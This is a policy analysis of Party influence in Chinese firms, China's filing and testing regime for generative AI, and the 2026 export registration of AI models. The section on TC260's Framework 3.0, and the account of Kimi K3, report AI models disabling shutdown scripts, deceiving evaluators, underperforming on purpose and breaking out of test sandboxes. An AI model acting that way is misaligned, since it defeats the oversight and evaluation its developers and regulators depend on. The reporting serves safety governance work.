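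SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance* describes three groups of new provisions. Symbolic provisions did little more than mention the party constitution. Personnel provisions let the Party nominate or supervise staff, and decision-making provisions required the board or the managers to consult the party committee first.

In total, 1,046 companies (30.4%) changed their charters. About nine in ten state-owned firms did so, as did almost 6% of private firms, although the policy did not apply to them. The firms that made changes adopted these provisions at the following rates:

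| Type of provision | State-owned firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 96.3% | 92% |
| Personnel | 52.3% | 15.7% |
| Decision-making | 57.9% | 25.2% |
| Managers must consult the party committee first (part of decision-making) | 41.4% | 13.8% |

The 92% is probably the share of private firms that adopted any symbolic provision. SCCEI describes it as the share that adopted only symbolic or minor provisions, which can't be right if a quarter of the same firms adopted decision-making provisions.

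The group figures for decision-making appear to be averages. Among state-owned firms, 74.4% required the board to consult the party committee and 41.4% required managers to, which averages to the group figure of 57.9%. If the private figure was calculated in the same way, about 37% of the private firms that changed their charters required the board to consult the Party, or about 2% of all listed private firms.

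The charter provision requiring managers to consult the party committee would matter most for AI safety, because managers usually decide whether to run another test or postpone a launch. It was among the least popular provisions in both state-owned and private firms. Lin and Milhaupt suggest that companies disliked it because it would let the Party intervene in daily management. They think most private firms that changed their charters did so to show loyalty. Private firms with politically connected directors or chief executives were the most likely to make changes, but these connections had little effect on how much power the new provisions gave the Party.

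The study stops in 2018 and leaves out unlisted start-ups and companies listed only abroad, which include many AI developers. Signs of loyalty have become more common since then. Almén and Carlsson cite a study of 4,089 listed firms in which more than 27% mentioned Xi Jinping in their annual reports or charters by 2021.

### Evidence that party organisations change what firms do

Almén and Carlsson examined three channels of party influence: ownership, party organisations and political signalling (the laws, speeches and crackdowns through which leaders show what they want). They reviewed Chinese rules and earlier research, and interviewed representatives of Swedish companies in China.

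The reviewed research links party organisations to how private firms behave. Firms with a party branch were more likely to offer stable jobs and sign labour contracts. A study of data from 2004 to 2015 found that firms with a party organisation did less to make their accounts look better, especially if the chief executive was also a party member. Another study found that profits fell after the state acquired more than 5% of a private firm, and attributed the fall partly to the party organisations that arrived with the investment.

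The accounting study is the most relevant to AI safety because it concerns whether companies report honestly to outsiders. But its result may reflect well-run firms being more willing to host a party organisation. Party secretaries who can spot false accounts may also lack the expertise to recognise a badly designed test for biological weapons knowledge.

The Swedish representatives saw no effect on their own companies' decisions. One compared party influence to Jesus: "everybody has heard of him, but nobody has seen him." Almén and Carlsson warn that a company with a worse experience might have refused to be interviewed. The Party also has reason to treat foreign firms more gently than Chinese ones, because foreign firms can leave China.

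Almén and Carlsson think that political signalling substantially influences private firms. In 2021 the government introduced strict new rules for financial technology, private education and other industries, partly to remind companies such as Alibaba and Tencent that it was in charge. Investors pulled out and the companies lost billions in value. Such a crackdown may make firms more cautious whether or not they have a party organisation, so the effect of the organisation itself is hard to isolate.

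### Whether private and state-owned firms differ in practice

Some scholars argue that ownership is a poor indicator of how much power the state has over a Chinese company. Milhaupt points out that private and state-owned firms have similar reasons to seek the authorities' protection when the rule of law is weak. Zeng adds that the Party controls the legislature, the courts and the government departments that issue permits, so it can pressure a company in which it owns no stake.

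Lin and Milhaupt found some support for this view in China's corporate social credit system, which scores companies on matters such as debt, legal compliance and charity. *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private?* (Kennedy and Mazzocco, 2023) summarises the results for 531 listed companies based in Zhejiang province. Companies with political connections scored higher, but neither state ownership nor party-building changes to the company's charter made a difference to the overall score.

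The charters and Zeng's interviews suggest that ownership still strongly affects how decisions are made. If the Party wanted a state-owned developer to postpone releasing a model, the party committee could stop the release proposal before it reached the board. In most private firms, the party organisation would have to persuade the managers, or officials would have to threaten the company from outside. A private firm might give in to a threat just as quickly, but the party organisation would have contributed little. Kennedy and Mazzocco recommend that foreign governments judge Chinese companies case by case, which seems sensible because both kinds of firm vary so much.

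### Special management shares at ByteDance and Alibaba

In 2013, Chinese leaders proposed special management shares, also called golden shares, as a way to sell majority stakes in state media companies without losing control of them. State bodies later began to buy these shares in technology companies that the state had never owned.

The best-known case is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In April 2021 a state-owned company acquired 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a unit that holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news service Toutiao. The buyer belonged to three state entities, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator (Yang and Goh, 2021). The state gained no stake in TikTok or in the parent company.

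The Chinese state paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000) for its stake in a key ByteDance unit, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That is exactly 1% of the unit's registered capital, so the state seems to have paid face value, even though ByteDance is one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

The deal also put an official, Wu Shugang, on the unit's three-member board. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Financial Times report that Wu has a say in business strategy, investments, mergers and profit distribution, and votes on the group's top three executives and their pay. Almén and Carlsson add that he has authority over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. But other reports suggest that Wu rarely attends meetings and that ByteDance usually deals with the regulator directly.

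The state acquired similar stakes in two Alibaba units in late 2022, according to Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* (2023). A state media group bought 1% of a unit of the video service Youku and appointed one of its managers to the board. A company under the regulator's investment fund then bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, whose registered business is "research and experimentation". The Financial Times reported that the purchases were meant to tighten control over content on Youku and on Alibaba's web browser.

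One director out of three can't win a vote alone, so these seats matter mainly for the information they provide, any veto attached to them and the regulator behind them. The regulator doesn't need shares to put pressure on a company. It and other agencies summoned companies to 11,159 formal interviews in 2024, by von Carnap's count. Sources told Reuters that a golden share also helps a company get licences for online news and video, so a company that wants this help has a reason to keep the state's director happy.

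The known golden shares are poorly placed for monitoring frontier models, because a director of a unit that holds video licences has no obvious right to see test results for a model that another subsidiary is building. The regulator's fund has also invested in the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk, but an ordinary investment need not carry special rights, and von Carnap found only vague reports of a golden share at SenseTime.

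### Could the Party carry a safety requirement into a firm?

If China's leaders decided that developers must test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before giving it to their own staff, party committees could pass the instruction down quickly. Party members inside each company could check whether engineers followed it, so officials would not have to wait for a product launch. At Tencent, for example, members might already be in suitable jobs to do this, since more than 80% of the company's new party members at the time of the 2018 campaign were team leaders or core technicians.

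The work of Tencent's party members is less encouraging. The deputy secretary's information security team was also responsible for guiding public opinion, and it aimed to convey the voice of the Party. At ByteDance, too, officials have cared most about content. In 2018 the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a self-criticism admitting to failures of content moderation and pledging loyalty to socialist values. If the officials above a party organisation judge it by what users can read and watch, its members will probably spend their time on content.

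Party members also depend on the company for their salaries. The legal scholar Colin Hawes, whom Almén and Carlsson cite, argues that this gives them a reason to put the firm's interests ahead of the Party's. In 2021 the Party reported that 64% of party committee secretaries in private firms were also senior managers there. The person responsible for telling the Party about a dangerous model could therefore be an executive whose bonus depends on launching it.

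Companies can also use their party organisations to ask the government for help. One interviewee described a company with almost 5,000 employees that was losing money while local officials tried to take part of its earnings. Its party organisation helped it win support from the provincial government. That was probably a good result, but an AI developer could use the same connections to ask for an exemption from a safety rule.

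Party members must protect the Party's secrets, and a submission to the Australian Senate argued that this duty could conflict with legal duties to inform investors and foreign regulators. Even if a party organisation does its job well and quickly warns Beijing about a model, the foreign companies using that model might never receive the warning.

Nothing in this research or reporting documents a party organisation or special share changing how an AI company tested a model, protected its weights or decided on a release. The nearest example concerns passenger safety rather than AI models. In 2018, the ride-hailing company Didi planned to hire more party members as role models during a safety overhaul. Almén and Carlsson see this partly as an attempt to placate the authorities.

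Party organisations could have intervened in private. Meg Rithmire, a Harvard scholar of Chinese business, told The China Project that researchers do not know systematically how party cells influence companies' decisions. But there is plenty of public evidence of the Party's interest in content, including a founder's apology and a named official on a board. If party organisations regularly ordered safety tests or held back models, some similar evidence would probably have appeared by now.

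## China's filing system for generative AI services

A company can't lawfully offer most chatbots to the Chinese public until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has checked them. In this procedure, called filing, officials try out a product before launch and can keep it off the market until they are satisfied. Investment funds and golden shares don't clearly give the state that power over a release, and party members inside a company may or may not warn officials about a new chatbot. Filing is therefore the Chinese government's most promising way to require tests of dangerous capabilities, although officials have so far used it mostly to control the content of chatbots' answers.

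### How the 2023 rules became milder

The legal basis for filing is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in the study *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that in practice this covers typical public chatbots and image generators.

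The draft that the CAC published for comment in April 2023 was much stricter. It would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no company that trains on a large part of the internet could honestly do. Model output would have had to meet the same standard. If a model produced a prohibited answer, the provider would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. Companies and legal scholars objected that the technology couldn't meet these demands.

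The final version only requires providers to take effective measures to improve their data and the accuracy of the output, and it drops the three-month deadline. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Industry comment was probably not the only reason for these changes. China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and the agencies that issued the final text with the CAC included the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, which exist partly to promote new technology. The draft had also referred to an older type of security assessment that involves the police. Bit Wise found that the CAC alone now enforces the rules.

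### From first contact to launch

Suppose a company in Shanghai has built a chatbot and wants to open it to the public. The steps below come from Bit Wise, who read the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and described a procedure that kept changing.

1. The company registers its algorithm. This older procedure dates from 2022 and is largely a formality.
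2. The company and the regulator establish that the chatbot also needs the more thorough filing for large models. Some sources describe the company as making the first move, while others think the CAC always does.
3. The company tests the model and assembles its documents: a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for the people who label its data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
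4. It creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. Officials question the chatbot, or outside agencies do so for them. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they try again, sometimes for several rounds.
5. The provincial office sends the documents to the national CAC. In some provinces this may be all the office does, with the testing left to others.
6. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office publishes it and the company can launch. Officials stay in contact with the company afterwards, much as they do with social media platforms.

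A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model usually follows a simpler procedure. A travel agency that connects its app to a filed chatbot model, for example, registers the app with the provincial office and doesn't have to file the model again. This registration is separate from the algorithm registration in step 1. The simpler procedure makes sense if the app only passes questions to the model. It is less reassuring if the app also lets the model run code or spend money, because the model may not have been tested with those powers.

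By August 2024, the CAC had accepted filings for 190 models. Its year-end notice gave totals of 302 filed services and 105 registered applications, and both will have grown considerably since then. The CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful filings, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. So the totals don't show how often the regulator has delayed a launch or made a company change its model.

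### The 31 risks and the question banks

In step 3, the company can follow a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but it was written to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

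The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damage to someone's health, defamation, breach of privacy |
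| Failures in services with higher safety requirements | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

To test for these risks, a provider compiles three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider has some choice over the rest.

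The other two banks have at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse to answer, and the other contains questions it should answer. The latter include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

The tester then draws random samples from the banks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
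|---|---|---|---|
| Main bank, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Main bank, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

The provider runs these tests first. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods, but a provider that writes its own questions can easily train the model on them. The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a reasonable way to make a chatbot safer, but the model may then behave worse on unfamiliar questions than its score suggests. The officials' own questions in step 4 are therefore an important check.

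CSET's editors doubt that the regulator can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

### Why a 90% pass mark can't work for weapons

The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, with no separate mark for each risk. Suppose a company's main bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 about the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of these. A model that answers all 25 badly and everything else well will score 97.5%. If it failed every question on four risks of this size, it would still score about 90%, roughly the pass mark.

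If officials added help with biological weapons as a 32nd risk, again with 50 questions, a model that gave expert help every time could pass the main test. The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions were about biological weapons, about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and a model that answered all of those and refused the rest would still have refused 96%.

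A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for insults or inaccurate history, because each bad answer does limited harm and the company can correct the model when people complain. When a user wants help making a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a single usable answer may be enough, and the user can keep asking. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a user who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

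Even if a model gives no bad answers to 1,000 questions, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, someone who asked 500 questions would have a 78% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

These figures exaggerate the danger in some ways. An attacker who got a bad answer would still need materials and laboratory skills to make a weapon. Attempts with similar wording aren't independent. The standard also requires providers to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal requests, although an attacker could open several accounts. But raising the pass mark wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the test measures how often a finished chatbot gives a bad answer, not what the model can do when someone skilled tries hard to get help from it. A dangerous-capability test measures that, ideally with the model's safeguards removed.

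### Registration or licence?

Accounts differ on how much power filing gives the CAC. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law scholar, cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks regulators made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

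The wording of the law supports Angela Zhang. Article 17 refers companies to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after launching its service, so the filing isn't a licence. But the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise described test accounts and repeated rounds of changes before launch, which supports Sheehan. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the filing. That low share is weaker evidence of a strict regulator, because research institutes had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to launch them.

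Angela Zhang and Sheehan may partly be describing different procedures. Zhang's account fits the easy algorithm registration, and Sheehan's fits the filing for large models. For a leading company's public chatbot, the evidence from 2024 better supports Sheehan's account.

The CAC may have relaxed the procedure since then. One lawyer said the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thorough checks only for high-risk models. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. Limiting thorough checks to high-risk models could benefit frontier safety if it gave testers more time for the most capable models, but it would do little if the agency judged risk by a model's popularity with the public.

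Angela Zhang has also argued that the Chinese government's roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator create tensions that shape its AI rules. The CAC works for a state that wants its AI companies to succeed, and some local governments subsidise them. Officials who have the power to delay a model therefore may not use it over a danger they have never asked companies to test for.

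### Which frontier risks the rules cover

The binding rules hardly mention frontier risks. Under the Interim Measures, providers must uphold socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect other people's rights and make their services reasonably transparent and reliable. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added only general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

None of the standard's 31 risks is specifically about helping to build a weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. A tester could still classify instructions for making nerve gas as a danger to national security, or as other content that the law prohibits. The standard also has some security requirements for developers, who must check their models for backdoors, fix vulnerabilities in their software, and separate their training systems from the ones that serve users.

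In a February 2024 document, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told developers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, and specifically mentioned models that replicate themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage. TC260 based its 2025 standard on the earlier document, but the standard's requirements do not include the passage.

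Frontier risks do appear in guidance and voluntary commitments. In September 2025, TC260 published emergency guidelines for generative AI services. They define four levels of severity and cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories promised to assess models before release and test them throughout their life cycle.

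It is harder to tell what these companies test. DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities, but it hasn't published the results. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results. Some companies probably test more than they disclose. But a review of more than 40 policy documents from China and the United States, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that Chinese labs had not yet systematically adopted dangerous-capability tests.

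### Loss of control in three versions of the national framework

TC260 has written most about loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published in three versions under the CAC's guidance. The official English text of the first version, released on 9 September 2024, presents the framework as a way to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). In that version, TC260 could not rule out that AI might one day obtain resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts.

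In the second version, released in September 2025, TC260 described a sudden leap in an AI system's intelligence that might come before such a struggle, and added "preventing loss of control" to its governance principles. It also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in an article for the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw the new version as reflecting growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

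The third version, released on 14 September 2026, describes events that have already happened. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the section on risks within models includes:

- taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation
- deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities
- changing or disabling a shutdown script in order to continue a task
- performing worse on purpose after recognising a test
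- breaking out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score.

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and doesn't name the models. The last case closely resembles OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The committee also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether humans will be able to foresee and control how fast and in what direction it develops.

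The same document calls innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety. A Chinese developer could cite it to justify both testing a model for deception and building that model faster.

Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The CAC's own centre for data and technical support helped to draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The people who set the CAC's filing requirements therefore know about these dangers, but they don't yet require chatbots to pass a test for them.

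### The standards China is planning

The new standards and tests officials announced in 2026 mostly concern more familiar risks. In July, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will also test for 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, so the research centre is probably using the same list. The tests will include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which would also be useful in a weapons test, but neither weapons nor loss of control is among the benchmark's six main areas.

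On 24 November, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 49 cover particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 cover general matters, including data governance, security and trustworthiness. China has also drafted an international guideline with other countries on the risks of generative AI. The regulator mentioned the risks of deepfakes and the poisoning of models with corrupted data.

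Plans for domestic rules look more promising. At a press conference on 3 November, an official of 国家发展改革委 (the NDRC) said that China would write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI and speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. He said it would also push companies to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities. The safety standards could cover training and internal use, which filing doesn't. However, the official didn't mention dangerous-capability tests, and he also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes that would give companies more room for mistakes.

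### Could filing include tests for catastrophic risks?

Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier risks to the existing system by requiring leading developers to adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company says in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would cause concern and how it would respond. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to any model that gave beginners substantial help with a biological weapon.

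These policies could fit into China's existing emergency-response system. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks that need monitoring and prevention. The system has four phases, in which the authorities prepare for emergencies, watch for early signs of them, limit the harm once one begins, and help with the recovery. Regular capability tests would help to spot the early signs, and a safety policy would be part of the preparation because it would give the developer a plan for responding to an alarming test result.

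Filing would give these promises some force. A developer would submit its safety policy with the other documents in step 3, and the CAC would accept the filing only if the model also passed tests for catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues suggest using tests that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has already developed. The laboratory and Concordia AI have also published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

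Voluntary promises have a poor record. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, and none had by the end of 2025. Eight of the 20 signatories worldwide had broken the same promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. If developers needed an acceptable policy to launch, they would at least have to write one, but the CAC would also have to check that they followed it.

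The procedure already does several useful things. It gives officials access before launch, lets them ask for changes, and prevents the company from earning money from the Chinese public until they agree. The 2025 standard shows they are willing to set numerical pass marks. But the CAC would have to change at least three things before the procedure could work for frontier models.

The first is access, because an ordinary test account gives officials a chatbot with its filters switched on. To find out what the model can do, they would need a version without safeguards, along with the software tools and computing power that an attacker might use. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times. A bank of 2,000 questions wouldn't have revealed that ability.

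Officials would also need different testers. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the current inspections focus on content, and a person who can spot a forbidden political opinion may not know whether a laboratory protocol would work. The CAC could hire specialists, including those at the Shanghai laboratory. Only a handful of developers build frontier models, so the cost should be manageable if the agency doesn't apply the same tests to hundreds of small chatbots.

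Each catastrophic risk would also need its own threshold. Averaging test results on biological weapons with those on defamation could let a model pass despite dangerous failures, which is also the problem with the 90% pass mark. A single alarming result should lead to further tests, and the launch should stop if they confirm the danger.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that companies might underreport what they find, that government rules might become rigid, and that capability tests can miss dangers nobody has anticipated. None of these limits seems a good reason to leave the tests out of the filing, though each is a reason to want independent testers.

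### What the filing misses

Even with much better tests, the filing would come late in a model's development. The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that uses a model only internally, so its staff could work with the model for months before officials received a test account. A university can also build a powerful model without filing it, provided the model isn't offered to the public.

The filing requirement applies less clearly to services for businesses. Bit Wise reports accounts of officials applying it to some products meant only for companies, but found that the rules were generally much lighter for them. Some developers might focus on business customers for this reason, or launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. A service offered only abroad falls outside the Measures, though China's separate export registration might cover it.

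Updates are another weak point. The standard requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessments after an important update. They must also amend their filings when necessary, and officials may ask questions at any time. But a model could still gain a dangerous ability in an update that only its developer has tested.

Chinese authorities can also act outside the filing system. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers should get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

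Officials would not learn from either measure what an unreleased model is doing inside the company that built it. They could learn this from the incident reporting that the NDRC has promised, if the rules cover internal use and define what counts as an incident. Otherwise, each developer will decide for itself whether to report an escape from a test environment.

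## China's export registration for AI models and DeepSeek's release policy

Filing covers what companies offer to the Chinese public. It doesn't clearly cover a model that a company licenses to a foreign customer, or one whose weights it publishes for anyone in the world to download. In October 2026 the Chinese government began to monitor these releases too, by requiring companies to register certain AI technologies before exporting them. Its rules mainly protect sensitive data and China's technological position. In December DeepSeek published a policy aimed much more directly at preventing severe harm, under which it might not publish the weights of its strongest models. The policy disappeared from DeepSeek's website within a day.

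### From private meetings to a public draft

In June and early July 2026, officials led by the commerce ministry met technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Reuters reported this from three unnamed sources in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The officials were considering limits on both closed and open models, including some that the companies hadn't released yet. They also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Nothing was settled, and the limits might have applied only to future models.

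Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which could exploit software vulnerabilities and which Washington might use against China. Because of this fear, the Chinese government might demand dangerous-capability tests at home. It might also want its own equivalent of Mythos, as Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, publicly urged.

The government also wanted to stop companies from leaving with their technology. Manus, a start-up that had built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the NDRC ordered the parties to cancel the deal. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) says this case pushed the government towards clearer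 export rules, under which companies would know in advance what they couldn't take abroad.

Officials began drafting those rules in the first half of 2026, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a 22 October post by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. They consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said that the technical criteria for AI kept changing after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' requests.

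The meetings with Alibaba and the others were probably part of this consultation. If so, the outcome was fairly good for the companies, because the published draft does not cover foreigners' online access to Chinese models. Companies had won similar concessions in 2023, when the internet regulator softened its draft rules on generative AI.

### The duty to register and the draft list

The commerce and science ministries published the result on 16 October. Their announcement, 商务部、科技部's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November. The announcement also contains an order that took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register exports of those 40 technologies with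 the commerce ministry beforehand.

A company has to register in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
- It licenses the technology for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity, as would have happened with Manus if Meta had bought the technology's Chinese owner.
- The commerce ministry has specifically told companies to register some other kind of export.

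Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then tell the ministry who they are, who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much they expect to earn. The main information officials ask for doesn't include safety tests, so they may not learn what a model can do.

The catalogue would be much stricter, banning the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and requiring a licence for the other 26. But until the ministries bring a final version into force, the numerical limits in the draft only determine what a company must register and do not stop it from exporting anything.

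DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations by 22 October, according to 玉渊谭天. Some English coverage made registration sound like permission. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) says the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", but the Chinese sentence is closer to saying that they registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. Neither company had replied to Reuters' questions about the registrations.

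If the account is right, publishing weights can count as an export that a company must register, and the whole procedure took less than a week. That would have left officials little time to examine the model for dangerous capabilities, unless they had started earlier.

### Compute, size and rank

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests:

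- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Separate rules on training data apply to models of any size. Companies could not export a model trained on China's "core data" and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". Both are official categories for data that matters to national security.

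The first two tests can give different answers because many recent models are sparse. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters, called the active ones, for each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The training takes about:

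6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is less than a fifth of the compute limit, and the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach it. But if the model has 2.1 trillion parameters in total, it is over the size limit and restricted anyway. A model that used all 2.1 trillion for every token would need about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations and would exceed both limits. The rule of thumb doesn't count later stages such as reinforcement learning, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

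The size test already matters. 荣 names three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten, so the ranking test would restrict it if its weights weren't already public.

The ranking test makes sense for protecting a technological lead, but it measures danger poorly. Suppose the tenth-best model in the world can help an amateur break into a power company's network. A year later, twenty better models may exist. The old one would then drop out of the ranking but keep that ability, and its developer could export it without a licence unless it is large enough to meet another test.

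In published answers to reporters' questions, the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised to take technologies off the list promptly once they were no longer advanced. This suggests that the ministry is not mainly worried about misuse, because officials who were would first want to know whether an outdated technology was still dangerous.

### Why online access doesn't count as an export

The spokesperson said the decision depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests) receives answers, while the developer keeps the weights. If the customer installs the model on its own servers, the technology has moved. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the same distinction between deployment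 abroad and API access.

The table below shows how the ministry would treat the main ways of offering a restricted model abroad. The last column is a judgement about safety, not part of the ministry's explanation.

| Way of offering the model | Treatment under the draft | Can the developer still withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app, API or other online service | Not a technology export | Yes |
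| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Not a technology export | Often not |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | Yes |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence required | Often not |
| New release of open weights | Automatic licence | No |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls | No |

The exemption for online access suits exporters, who can keep selling their models to foreign users. It also has some merit for safety, because a developer that runs its own model can monitor customers and cut them off. However, a criminal can still get a working cyberattack from a chatbot without having its weights.

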